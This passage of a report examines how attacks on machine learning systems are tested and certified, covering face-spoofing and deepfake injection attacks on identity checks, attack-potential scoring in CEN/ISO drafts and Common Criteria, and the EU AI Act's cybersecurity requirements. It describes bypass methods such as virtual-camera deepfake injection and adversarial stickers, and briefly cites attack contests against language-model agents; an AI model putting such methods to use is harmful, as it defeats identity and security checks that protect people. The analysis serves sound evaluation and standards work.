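ID R&D's algorithm was among the best in the test. Its six rates average 16%, but an attacker who knew its weaknesses would choose type 4 or 7 and get past it 42% of the time. The undisclosed types look especially hard to detect partly because NIST revealed only the types that several developers detected well.

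An algorithm can detect every photo attack in one test and still miss some when the photos are zoomed in. An algorithm from another company, Idemia, missed none of the 1,417 ordinary photo attacks, which puts the 95% upper limit on its miss rate at about 0.2%. It missed 2.8% when zooming in hid the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands, which the algorithm may have relied on to detect the fakes.

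Ngan and colleagues ran every algorithm on the same stored pictures, so the results are highly repeatable. The evaluation did not cover detectors that use special hardware or ask the user to move. It is also more than three years old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Going around the camera

All these tests assume that the attacker puts something in front of a camera. In a remote identity check, however, the camera belongs to the person being checked. In an injection attack, the attacker installs a virtual camera, a program that the bank's website treats as a real one, and uses it to feed in a deepfake video of the victim. The video has no paper edge or screen glare to detect, and live face-swapping software lets the attacker turn their head when asked.

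The ISO/IEC 30107 standards don't cover injection, and neither did NIST's evaluation. Version 4.1 of FIDO's rules requires vendors of selfie checks to document their protection against injection, but the laboratory only reviews the documents. A product could therefore withstand all 2,100 attempts with fakes and still accept an injected video.

Good detectors may even have encouraged the change of tactics. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the French testing company CLR Labs explains that the best detectors easily recognise a fake on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat on a large scale, because software can send the same video many times, while a mask has to be made and worn.

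Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard* describes research by the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo, which found that injected faces are more often real than AI-generated. Most attackers used basic virtual cameras. A detector that checks only for signs of AI generation would miss a stolen video of the victim, so a system also has to check where the video came from.

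Another defence is to test for something the attacker cannot prepare in advance. In one method that Biometric Update describes, the phone's screen shows shapes in random order, and the system checks that their reflections appear in the user's eyes in the same order. A deepfake would have to reproduce each reflection in real time.

### Scoring effort instead of counting successes

The European standards body CEN responded with *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification also known as CEN/TS 18099. CEN approved it for provisional use in October 2024, initially for three years. A worldwide standard based on it is in development and is planned for publication in 2027.

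The first draft of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), no longer uses the attack success rate to decide whether a product passes. Instead, evaluators look for any attack that works and can be repeated at least once. They score its difficulty with a method adapted from security certification, adding points for the effort needed to find the attack and to repeat it. An attack with 30 to 39 points counts as Substantial, and one with 40 or more as High. A product fails if a working attack is rated at or below the level of the test.

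Imagine, for example, that experts break a product after three weeks of work, and that somebody later publishes a tool that automates most of the attack:

| Factor | Points at first | Points after the tool appears |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 5 |
| Expertise | 11 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 6 | 6 |
| Access to the product | 4 | 4 |
| Access to the victim's face | 8 | 8 |
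| Human supervision | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 27 |

In a test at the Substantial level, the product passes at first because the attack is harder than those it must resist, but it fails once the tool is available. Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) presents falling scores as an advantage because the method can keep up with technology without a new list of attacks. But falling scores also mean that a certificate can become outdated without any change to the product.

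The verdict also depends on the evaluators' skill. For a Substantial test, the draft requires at least ten species of injected material, two injection methods and 25 working days. If the evaluators cannot get any injection to work in that time, they do not have to prepare the fake videos. A more skilled team might succeed in the same 25 days and fail the product. Tests that attack image classifiers have the same problem.

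Published results so far are nearly perfect. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* reports that none of 900 injection attempts succeeded against Idemia's software, which wrongly rejected two of 300 genuine users. If the attempts were independent and represented one population of attacks, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.3%. But the laboratory used ten species of attack. If it made 90 attempts with each, the upper limit for each species would be 3.3%.

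Fewer than a dozen vendors had announced such tests by then. The number is likely to grow, because a European standard for identity checks by trust services, such as electronic signature providers, requires a High-level test for its stricter level of identity proofing.

### Conditions that other models lack

The presentation test works largely because the attacker has a narrow goal, which is to get the system to accept a fake as one particular person. The system's decision shows whether the attack succeeded. By contrast, evaluators of chatbots often disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

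The camera also limits the attacker, who has to hold up or wear something, and making a convincing object takes time and materials. A laboratory can cover many of the cheap options with 14 species of such objects, whereas the number of possible messages to a language-model agent is practically unlimited. The test is incomplete even for physical attacks, because FIDO's examples do not include patterns computed to fool the model, a physical form of adversarial example.

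Finally, FIDO maintains the list of attacks. In 2023 it added deepfake videos shown on a screen, and it expects to move attacks to lower levels as they become easier to carry out. Research on malware detectors has no comparable body that decides which changes to a program every laboratory must try.

The second condition does not hold for injection attacks. An attacker who can replace the video controls every pixel and can automate the attempts, so the task becomes more like attacking an ordinary image classifier. The success rate for a type of paper mask is then irrelevant, and the laboratory must again search for an attack that nobody has listed.

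### Verification and identification under the AI Act

The AI Act lists remote identification as a high-risk use. In remote identification, a system searches for a face among many people, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. The list excludes systems whose sole purpose is verification, which means confirming that a person is who they claim to be. This is the task that FIDO certifies.

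Someone trying to avoid identification only needs to look unlike themselves. Ngan and colleagues tested 27 of the algorithms separately on this kind of attack. On undisclosed type 4, the best algorithm missed 62% of evasion attacks, compared with 13% for impersonation, again with 1% of genuine pictures wrongly flagged. For silicone masks, the lowest miss rate was 5% for evasion and zero for impersonation.

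Those pictures showed one cooperative person facing a fixed camera. A test for remote identification would also need pictures of people who are walking, partly hidden or far away, and its own list of disguises.

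## Common Criteria: certifying security without measuring it

The points system in the draft standard for injection attacks comes from Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for certifying the security of IT products such as routers, smart cards and operating systems. More than 30 countries recognise its certificates, and many government buyers require them. Evaluators check a list of claims about a product, search for flaws for a limited time and score the effort each successful attack requires. This process does not measure how secure the product is, so regulators have no such measurement to copy for machine learning.

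### What a certificate claims

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a study of failed evaluations by a former evaluator, describes the process:

1. The vendor writes a security target. This document names the exact version of the product, draws a boundary around the parts to be evaluated and lists the security functions that the vendor claims.
2. An accredited laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, sets up the product by following the vendor's own instructions.
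3. The laboratory tests each claimed function. If a router is supposed to reject outdated encryption, the evaluator offers it outdated encryption and records the response.
4. The laboratory looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them.
5. A national authority reviews the work, and the product gets its certificate.

A Common Criteria certificate means that a specific version of a product, in a specific configuration, met the requirements in its security target. It does not cover later versions or anything outside the boundary of the evaluation, so a vendor can get a certificate even if the evaluators never examined the product's most popular features.

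Tests of claimed functions are easy to repeat. In one of Patel's examples, a vendor claims twelve encryption options and the evaluator finds nine. A second laboratory running the same test would also find nine.

Patel argues that a machine learning component doesn't fit this approach. Its behaviour is a learned function, which nobody can list and check entry by entry. Its version changes whenever the weights do, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. It is also unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state.

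### Five levels of vulnerability analysis

The search for vulnerabilities has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, which differ in how thoroughly the evaluator searches and how capable an attacker the product must resist. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) expresses the attacker's capability as a score called attack potential.

| Level | How the evaluator searches | Attacker to resist | Lowest score allowed for a working attack |
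|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also an unstructured analysis of the product | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused analysis of suspicious areas; public sources include research papers | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical analysis, planned in advance | Moderate | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Methodical analysis, planned in advance | High | 25 |

The European Union's own certification scheme, EUCC, is based on Common Criteria. It is the first scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act and has applied since February 2025. A "substantial" certificate requires AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and a "high" certificate requires AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5.

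At every level, the methodology breaks each task into prescribed steps called work units, but as Patel puts it, "There is no work unit for finding an unknown flaw." The depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

### Adding up the attacker's effort

When an attack works, the evaluator scores it on five factors and adds up the points:

$$\text{attack potential}=T+E+K+W+Q$$

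| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time (T) | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; for two, three, four, five and six months 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise (E) | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target (K) | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity (W) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
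| Equipment (Q) | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

- Elapsed time covers finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- A proficient person knows how this type of product protects itself. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms and can devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs experts from clearly different fields, such as chip hardware and cryptography.
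- Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares with partners under a confidentiality agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams, and critical knowledge is limited to a few people.
- The window of opportunity is the access that the attacker needs. It is easy if the attack takes less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, and moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer than 100 copies. If nobody could get enough access, the attack doesn't count.
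- Standard equipment includes ordinary computers and downloaded tools. Specialised equipment takes some effort to obtain, and bespoke equipment has to be specially made, is very expensive or is subject to controls.

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. If the easiest attack that works scores 21, the product can pass at AVA_VAN.4 but fails at AVA_VAN.5.

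The product's rating therefore depends on the lowest-scoring working attack the evaluator found. The evaluator may have missed an easier attack, so the rating can overestimate the product's resistance but not underestimate it. The same is true of robust accuracy measured by testing a model with attacks.

The points have no derivation. The methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to choose values between those in the table. The annex with this table is only advisory in the 2022 edition. The annex on vulnerability assessment became binding in the ISO (2026) edition, published in May.

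Even the official worked example doesn't match the table. In the example, an attacker guesses a four-digit code at a terminal that allows 60 guesses an hour. With 5,026 permitted codes, this takes about 42 hours on average. The attack gets a total of 1, which is classed as lower than Basic. But in the table, the Basic band starts at 0, and a time of up to a week plus easy access adds up to 2. Easy access also means less than a day, so 42 hours at the terminal would count as moderate access, which makes the total 5. The product fails at every level with any of these totals, but a difference of four points near a threshold would change the verdict.

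### An illustration: a sticker at the checkout

The following example is invented. A shop's automatic checkout uses a camera and a neural network to recognise goods. In three weeks, a laboratory makes a printed sticker that causes the camera to take a bottle of whisky for mineral water. The team adapts published attack software, rents graphics processors, consults a manual that the manufacturer gives only to installers, and spends ten days trying out stickers in the shop. Two evaluators score the attack:

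| Factor | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks: 4 | Three weeks: 4 |
| Expertise | Adapting the software takes an expert: 6 | The software does most of the work: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | The manual is confidential: 3 | The attack would have worked without it: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Ten days in the shop: 4 | Ten days in the shop: 4 |
| Equipment | Many graphics processors: 4 | Anyone can rent them: 0 |
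| Total | 21 (High) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) |

Both evaluators saw the same attack and can defend every entry. If they know of no easier attack, the first would let the product pass at AVA_VAN.4 and the second only at AVA_VAN.2. Under EUCC, AVA_VAN.4 corresponds to a "high" certificate and AVA_VAN.2 to a "substantial" one.

The score also leaves out how often the attack works, which is usually the main result when testing a machine learning model. A sticker that fools the camera on every scan gets the same points as one that works on one scan in five. Common Criteria's methodology lets evaluators adjust a rating if an attack relies on unlikely chance events, but gives no rule for doing so.

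Keeping a model secret also raises an attack's score. Suppose that a proficient attacker with an ordinary computer can break an image classifier in an afternoon, using its weights. The attack scores 3 if the weights are public and 14 if only a few employees can see them. The secret version could therefore pass at AVA_VAN.3, as long as no lower-scoring attack works without the weights, while the public version fails at every level. Carlini and colleagues instead advise assuming that the attacker knows the model.

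Evidence from the car industry, which rates the feasibility of attacks on a similar scale, suggests that large differences between ratings are realistic. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) finds that expert knowledge at the time of the rating can shift the points for time and expertise by up to 16. That is more than the width of any of the three bands below the open-ended top one, which span 14, 6 and 5 points. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) left out elapsed time because most of its attacks exploit hardware characteristics, for which this factor would be misleading. Its totals are therefore not comparable with totals from all five factors.

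### Certified products with serious flaws

In 2017, researchers published a flaw called ROCA, which let attackers calculate the private keys made by a widely used family of security chips. Laboratories had certified some of these chips as resistant to attackers with high attack potential. Patel also describes a certified device for entering card PINs whose evaluators had not thought of an attack as cheap as the one that defeated it. Researchers pushed a paperclip through a hole cut in the case until it touched a wire inside.

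Patel's account draws on one person's work at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and vulnerability analysis is the part furthest from that experience. It does not estimate how common such failures are. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) were more systematic. They trained software to match certified products with entries in NIST's database of vulnerabilities, which makes it possible to study which features of a certification are associated with better security. This comparison is also imperfect, because the number of known flaws in a product depends partly on how many people have looked for them.

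### Is security measurable at all?

Some researchers think the problem extends beyond the points table. In *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics* (2006), Steven Bellovin argued that software is brittle. One wrong line of code can give an attacker complete control, whereas a wall with one bad brick keeps most of its strength. A second layer of defence doesn't add a known amount of strength either, because an attacker who can exploit a flaw in the first layer passes through it unhindered. Nobody knows how many flaws remain or how hard the next one is to find, so Bellovin didn't expect a meaningful measure of security in the foreseeable future.

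Machine learning is better off in that robust accuracy is a defined quantity, measured from 0 to 100%, and verifiers can sometimes prove a minimum for it. But most models have adversarial examples for a large share of their inputs, so an attacker doesn't have to find a rare mistake in the code.

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed methods for quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008 and found that researchers had hardly ever checked them against data from systems in use. Many methods also borrowed assumptions from other fields, such as reliability engineering, where failures are accidental rather than deliberate. Verendel concluded that nobody had shown measurement to work, without claiming that it was impossible. The same criticism applies to robust accuracy within a pixel budget, since there is little evidence on whether real attackers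 do less damage to models that score higher.

Cormac Herley pointed out in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a certain safeguard is necessary. If a system without it goes ten years without a break-in, the safeguard's advocates can reply that the attack is still to come. As a result, new attacks add safeguards to the list of requirements, but no evidence ever removes one.

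A standard that required adversarial training for every image classifier would rest on a claim of this kind. Claims about a stated set of attacks, by contrast, can be refuted. For example, one altered picture would refute the claim that no change of up to 8/255 makes a model misclassify a particular image.

### The price of a break

Stuart Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) proposes measuring a system's strength by the market price of finding a new way to break it, which doesn't require knowing how many flaws remain. A developer can discover this price by offering a reward for a new flaw and raising the reward until somebody claims it. If nobody claims a $50,000 reward for a year, finding a flaw probably costs more than that, at least for people who know about the offer and have no better buyer. Customers could then compare the security of two products in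 dollars.

In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a method of taking over an Android phone without any action by its user. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe provides a rough comparison for language-model agents, and its prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack. This isn't a market price, because people also competed for recognition and nobody bought exclusive use of an attack. But it suggests that successful attacks are too plentiful for their price to be very informative.

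Schechter's measure works best when each break is a separate flaw that the developer can repair, making the next one harder to find. Retraining a model on one adversarial example usually leaves many others that still fool it. The buyer and seller must also agree on what counts as a break, which is harder for a harmful answer than for a hijacked phone. The UK AI Security Institute's count of expert hours is a related measure that uses time instead of money.

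### Strength in bits

Cryptographers state the strength of a cipher as the work that the best known attack requires. A cipher has 128-bit strength if that attack takes about 2^128 operations. This figure is also an upper bound, because someone may find a better attack. For example, NIST rates ordinary 2,048-bit RSA keys at 112 bits, but *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) estimates that breaking a key of that length with the ROCA flaw takes at most about 140 years on a single processor, or about 2^64 processor cycles.

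The evaluators of those chips could not have relied on the 112-bit figure, because it describes the algorithm and holds only if the product generates its keys properly. Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis similarly covers the product around the cryptographic algorithms but not weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

The same measure can be applied to image classifiers. AutoAttack needs at most about 7,600 passes through the network per picture, or roughly 2^13. Under this attack, the best CIFAR-10 model in the tests by Scionis and colleagues misclassifies about a third of the pictures. If one pass counts as one operation, those pictures have at most 13-bit security.

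Cryptography has two advantages that explain the gap. Making a cipher's key one bit longer doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user. No known setting does this for a neural network, and methods that make models more robust usually lower their accuracy. Cryptographers also base many products on a few mathematical problems that people have attacked for decades, whereas every newly trained model is a new target.

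### Adapting the method to machine learning

Several groups are nevertheless trying to extend Common Criteria to AI. Most of the work takes place in the ISO working group that maintains the standard. One project, ISO/IEC 25959, is a table of attack potential for image recognition based on deep learning. The British Standards Institution (BSI) invited comments on the proposal, *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, which gives the reasons for the project.

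The first reason is the number of known attacks. Evaluators have to search public sources for attacks that might apply to a product. About 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. At ten minutes per paper, reading the papers on adversarial attacks would take one person more than eleven weeks. Evaluators could use attack potential to discard attacks that are too difficult for the assumed attacker, but according to the proposal, the general table is unusable for deep learning without changes or extra guidance.

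There is a precedent for a specialised table. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapts the factors to devices such as payment terminals. For deep learning, the proposal suggests factors such as the number of queries to the model, the computing time on graphics processors, whether the attacker knows the model's internals, and how noticeable the alteration is. It gives three examples:

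- For personal use with little at stake, evaluators would concentrate on black-box attacks that need little knowledge of deep learning.
- For an automatic checkout, they would test physical attacks that have worked in the real world, such as stickers, and spend little time on faint digital changes.
- For self-driving cars, they would assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defences, and would turn promising digital attacks into physical ones.

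Queries and computing time are easier to count than expertise, so a table based on them could reduce disagreements between evaluators. But both depend on the attack method, and a better method may need only a hundredth of the queries. Discarding difficult attacks is also risky because their scores can fall later, as happened with injection attacks.

The project is at an early stage. The *Liaison Statement* (2026) of the working group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 listed it as a working draft in March. The group has also started ISO/IEC 26160, which ISO describes as a set of AI-specific notes for existing assurance requirements and work units. It may add a class of security requirements for AI, which could supply the missing statement of what a classifier should guarantee. The group is still studying whether AI fits the concept of a "target of evaluation", the product within the boundary set in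 the security target.

ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, proposes a common set of requirements for machine learning systems, with the AI Act in mind. Evaluators would use ordinary penetration testing on the assets specific to AI instead of attacking the model's predictions. Such tests suit the existing method well, since an evaluator can establish whether an intruder can steal the weights or replace the training data, but they would not measure how often the model misreads an altered picture.

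Researchers have also proposed their own scoring methods. *RMF* (2024) rates an attacker's effort by time, computing resources and number of steps, and tests this rating on two attacks against one neural network. *FRAME* (2025) combines an attack's feasibility and impact with its success rate, which the Common Criteria table omits. In *AI Security Assurance* (2025), Shukla, Wen and Katt use the vocabulary of Common Criteria in a general framework, but they have not yet tested it on a real system.

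Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the abbreviation BSI with the British institution, uses audits. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* adds requirements for machine learning to the office's general catalogue for cloud security. Independent auditors check whether providers meet these requirements, and the office neither takes part in the audits nor receives the reports. The office has since published a catalogue for banks and insurers. d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* presents it as a way to test AI systems systematically and traceably. Such an audit can establish that a provider tested its model against attacks, but the auditor has to judge whether those attacks were strong enough.

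ISO/IEC 25959 is intended to go further by putting numbers on the attacker's effort. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), its editors are drafting realistic attack scenarios and are also considering language models and agents. Testing the scores on a model product is so far only a possible future project. Until several laboratories have scored the same attacks on such a product, nobody will know how closely their totals agree.

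## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to attack. Article 15 states this requirement in general terms, and the European Commission has left the technical detail to standards bodies. Their draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, reached public enquiry in May 2026. The precision of the final standard will matter a great deal because many providers will assess their own systems.

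### What Article 15 requires

The text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 15* page names three qualities that a high-risk system must have: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Each has to reach an "appropriate level", and the system's performance on all three has to stay consistent over its whole lifecycle. The article gives no figure for any of them.

The fifth paragraph deals with deliberate attacks. A system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

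- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data
- model flaws, which the Act does not define.

The paragraph requires providers to take measures but doesn't link those measures to a test result. A provider that uses adversarial training has taken a measure against adversarial examples whether the model's robust accuracy is 60% or 6%. The result matters only in judging whether the measure is "appropriate" to "the relevant circumstances and the risks".

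Nolte and colleagues find two more reference points in Article 8: the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The second could serve as a relative pass mark, with each model compared to the best available ones. RobustBench makes this comparison for image classifiers, but it doesn't help the maker of a credit-scoring model.

Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system and which users can expect. A provider can hardly state a level of cybersecurity without some way of measuring it.

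### Article 15(2) does not name cybersecurity

The second paragraph of Article 15 instructs the Commission to encourage "benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. It names accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity. Since the Act uses "robustness" to mean resilience to accidental errors and faults, read literally, the paragraph covers methods for measuring the effect of a dirty camera lens but not of an attack.

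The Act can also be read more broadly, because it defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and accuracy under attack is arguably a relevant measure of that. Nolte and colleagues themselves describe the methods foreseen in this paragraph of the Act as covering both robustness and cybersecurity. They also point out that recital 27, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, still counts resistance to attack as "technical robustness". They think this may be left over from earlier policy documents, which did not separate robustness from cybersecurity. The broader reading makes more sense for a regulator, but the Commission could satisfy the narrower one without supporting any attack benchmarks.

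In either case, the Commission only has to "encourage" such methods "as appropriate". Tamponi and colleagues take the paragraph as an acknowledgement that benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking. The Commission has also tried to fill the gap through standards. In May 2023, before the Act became law, it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on topics including robustness and cybersecurity, with a deadline of April 2025.

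In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that general security standards could address many of the risks to AI systems. But it also found that existing standards did not fully reflect the special features of machine learning, particularly in metrics and test procedures. In some areas, ENISA considered the technology too immature for a standard.

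### Ambiguities that affect a test

Nolte and colleagues identify several unclear points in Article 15, including the level of resilience it requires. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. The wording suggests a slightly lower standard for attacks, which Nolte and colleagues explain by the provider's lack of control over what attackers do. A provider might therefore comply without using the strongest defence available.

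The Act also regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that an assessor should examine each component separately and then combine the results. Combining them is difficult because the system's error rate depends on whether the components fail on the same pictures. Suppose a filter rejects 90% of altered pictures and the classifier behind it, tested alone, classifies 60% of altered pictures correctly. If the two fail independently, 4% of the altered pictures cause an error. If the classifier misclassifies every picture that passes the filter, 10% do. An attacker who designs new pictures to defeat both components may cause even more errors, so separate tests cannot replace a test of the complete system.

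Providers may choose the accuracy metric, and their choice can change the result. For example, a program might check 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a tumour, and classify every scan correctly. If an attack then hides all 50 tumours, accuracy falls from 100% to 95%, but the share of tumours found falls from 100% to zero. Nolte and colleagues recommend research into "robustness hacking", which means choosing a metric that makes a model look good.

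The meaning of "consistent" performance is also unsettled. A statistician might measure it by how much a robustness score varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable and the Act sets no limit. A score can also fall because someone publishes a better attack, even if the model has not changed. It is unclear whether the provider would then be in breach.

Article 55 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, such as the largest language models. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must carry out and document adversarial tests and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. In English, "adequate" could mean a lower standard than "appropriate", but the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word for both, so the difference may be accidental.

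### Who checks compliance

Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring. The exception is biometric systems, which providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue as a substitute. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

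AI systems in products such as medical devices and toys follow the rules for the product, and Article 15 becomes part of that assessment.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Remote face identification | 2 December 2027 | A notified body, or the provider if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications |
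| AI-controlled infusion pump | 2 August 2028 | A notified body for medical devices |

Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. It confirms that these manufacturers keep this option, provided harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

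The cybersecurity standard therefore affects who checks a system as well as what they check. Once the full set of standards is available, some providers that would have needed an outside assessor, called a notified body, can assess their own systems. If the cybersecurity standard lacks measurable criteria, they will have no objective test to apply.

Notified bodies also face a shortage of skills, because judging an adaptive attack takes different expertise from checking the mechanics of a pump. The Digital Omnibus allows bodies already approved for certain products to assess AI systems too, if authorities have checked that they meet some of the AI Act's requirements. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each approval will specify the types of AI technology that the body may assess.

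### Routes through two other laws

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, such as an EUCC certificate, can also create a presumption of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

The presumption applies only to the Article 15 requirements that the certificate covers. A certificate for a camera's login and software updates gives an assessor no information about adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues add that the two laws define cybersecurity differently. The Cybersecurity Act counts both accidental and deliberate causes as threats to cybersecurity, while the AI Act treats accidental ones as a matter of robustness.

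The other route is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. The Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 42 under which high-risk systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act count as compliant with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15, so this route still depends on the same undefined level. Medical devices cannot use it because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

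The Cyber Resilience Act needs its own standards. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, began the approval process for 17 of them in August 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first publication to 18 November. The law takes full effect in December 2027, when the AI Act's first high-risk duties also begin.

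### Is a metric necessary?

On a strict view, a duty to reach a level of cybersecurity means little until someone defines the level and how to measure it, because a provider can't otherwise know in advance whether its system will pass. Nolte and colleagues therefore want standards and guidelines to define the required level and explain how to evaluate it.

Words such as "appropriate" don't help an assessor decide whether a defence is good enough, even if there are reasons to leave out a number. Regulators may argue that they apply such words to many products without a number, and that a bad number can be worse than none. For example, if the Act had required 50% robust accuracy in 2020, the image defence k-Winners-Take-All would have qualified on its published score, shortly before a stronger attack broke it.

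The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, proposed a way to comply even when the model itself cannot be made secure. Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues (2023) set out four principles in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*:

1. The Act's requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, of which the model is only one part.
2. Compliance requires a security risk assessment that considers how the system works and where people will use it.
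3. Providers should combine proven security practices with controls specific to AI and keep them up to date.
4. Current methods for securing AI models have limits, so some models may need protection from other parts of the system.

An invented example shows the strength of this approach. An infusion pump uses a neural network to choose a patient's dose, and an attacker alters the sensor readings to cause an overdose. Let s be the attack's success rate against the network and c the share of wrong doses that a nurse catches. Out of N attacks, the expected number that harm a patient is:

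$$H=N\,s\,(1-c)$$

If s is 30% and c is 90%, 1,000 attacks cause 30 overdoses. If a better attack raises s to 90%, they cause 90. The nurse reduces the harm, but the estimate still depends on a success rate that testing can only underestimate. By contrast, a mechanical limiter can make an overdose impossible whatever the success rate of attacks on the network, and a laboratory can test the limiter without attacking the network.

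But the limiter doesn't prevent an attacker from making the pump give too little medicine. The safe minimum depends on the patient's condition, which the network is supposed to assess. Junklewitz and colleagues similarly concede that for some systems, particularly those that rely on new kinds of AI, safeguards around the model may not be enough to comply with the Act. A provider should then not offer the system for a high-risk use until better protection exists.

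This concession lets an assessor using the risk-based approach reject a product, but it also brings back the problem of measuring robustness. Unless a safeguard works regardless of the model, the assessor needs an estimate of how often attacks succeed before deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Tamponi and colleagues agree that evaluation needs metrics and thresholds, but want them to be specific to each use. Protection against adversarial attacks is crucial for a self-driving car, they argue, but may be irrelevant for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. Which errors matter most also depends on the use. A video filter for children should block doubtful videos even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves.

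They identify three factors that should determine the test:

- **Use case:** a system that reads medical scans may have to cope with different scanners, radiation doses and patients.
- **Data:** images can suffer from noise or bad weather, while changes to text range from single characters to whole sentences.
- **Model:** different designs and training methods have different weaknesses.

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding more specific ones that list the relevant risks in each field and guide the choice of tests. They also propose a public repository of benchmarks and experience, and providers could suggest new methods. The Commission's request to the standards bodies already allows for sector-specific specifications, but the European standards system's existing report on the robustness of neural networks, CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR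 24029-1, gives only a general overview of methods.

Spoofing tests for face recognition support this proposal, since laboratories can work from a list of fakes that FIDO maintains for one narrow task. They also show how much work the proposal involves, because every field would need an organisation to keep its list of attacks current. Somebody independent would also have to vet the methods that providers submit, or providers could fill the repository with tests that their own products pass. Testers would still need strong attacks, even with a well-chosen list.

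### What "objective criteria" means in prEN 18282

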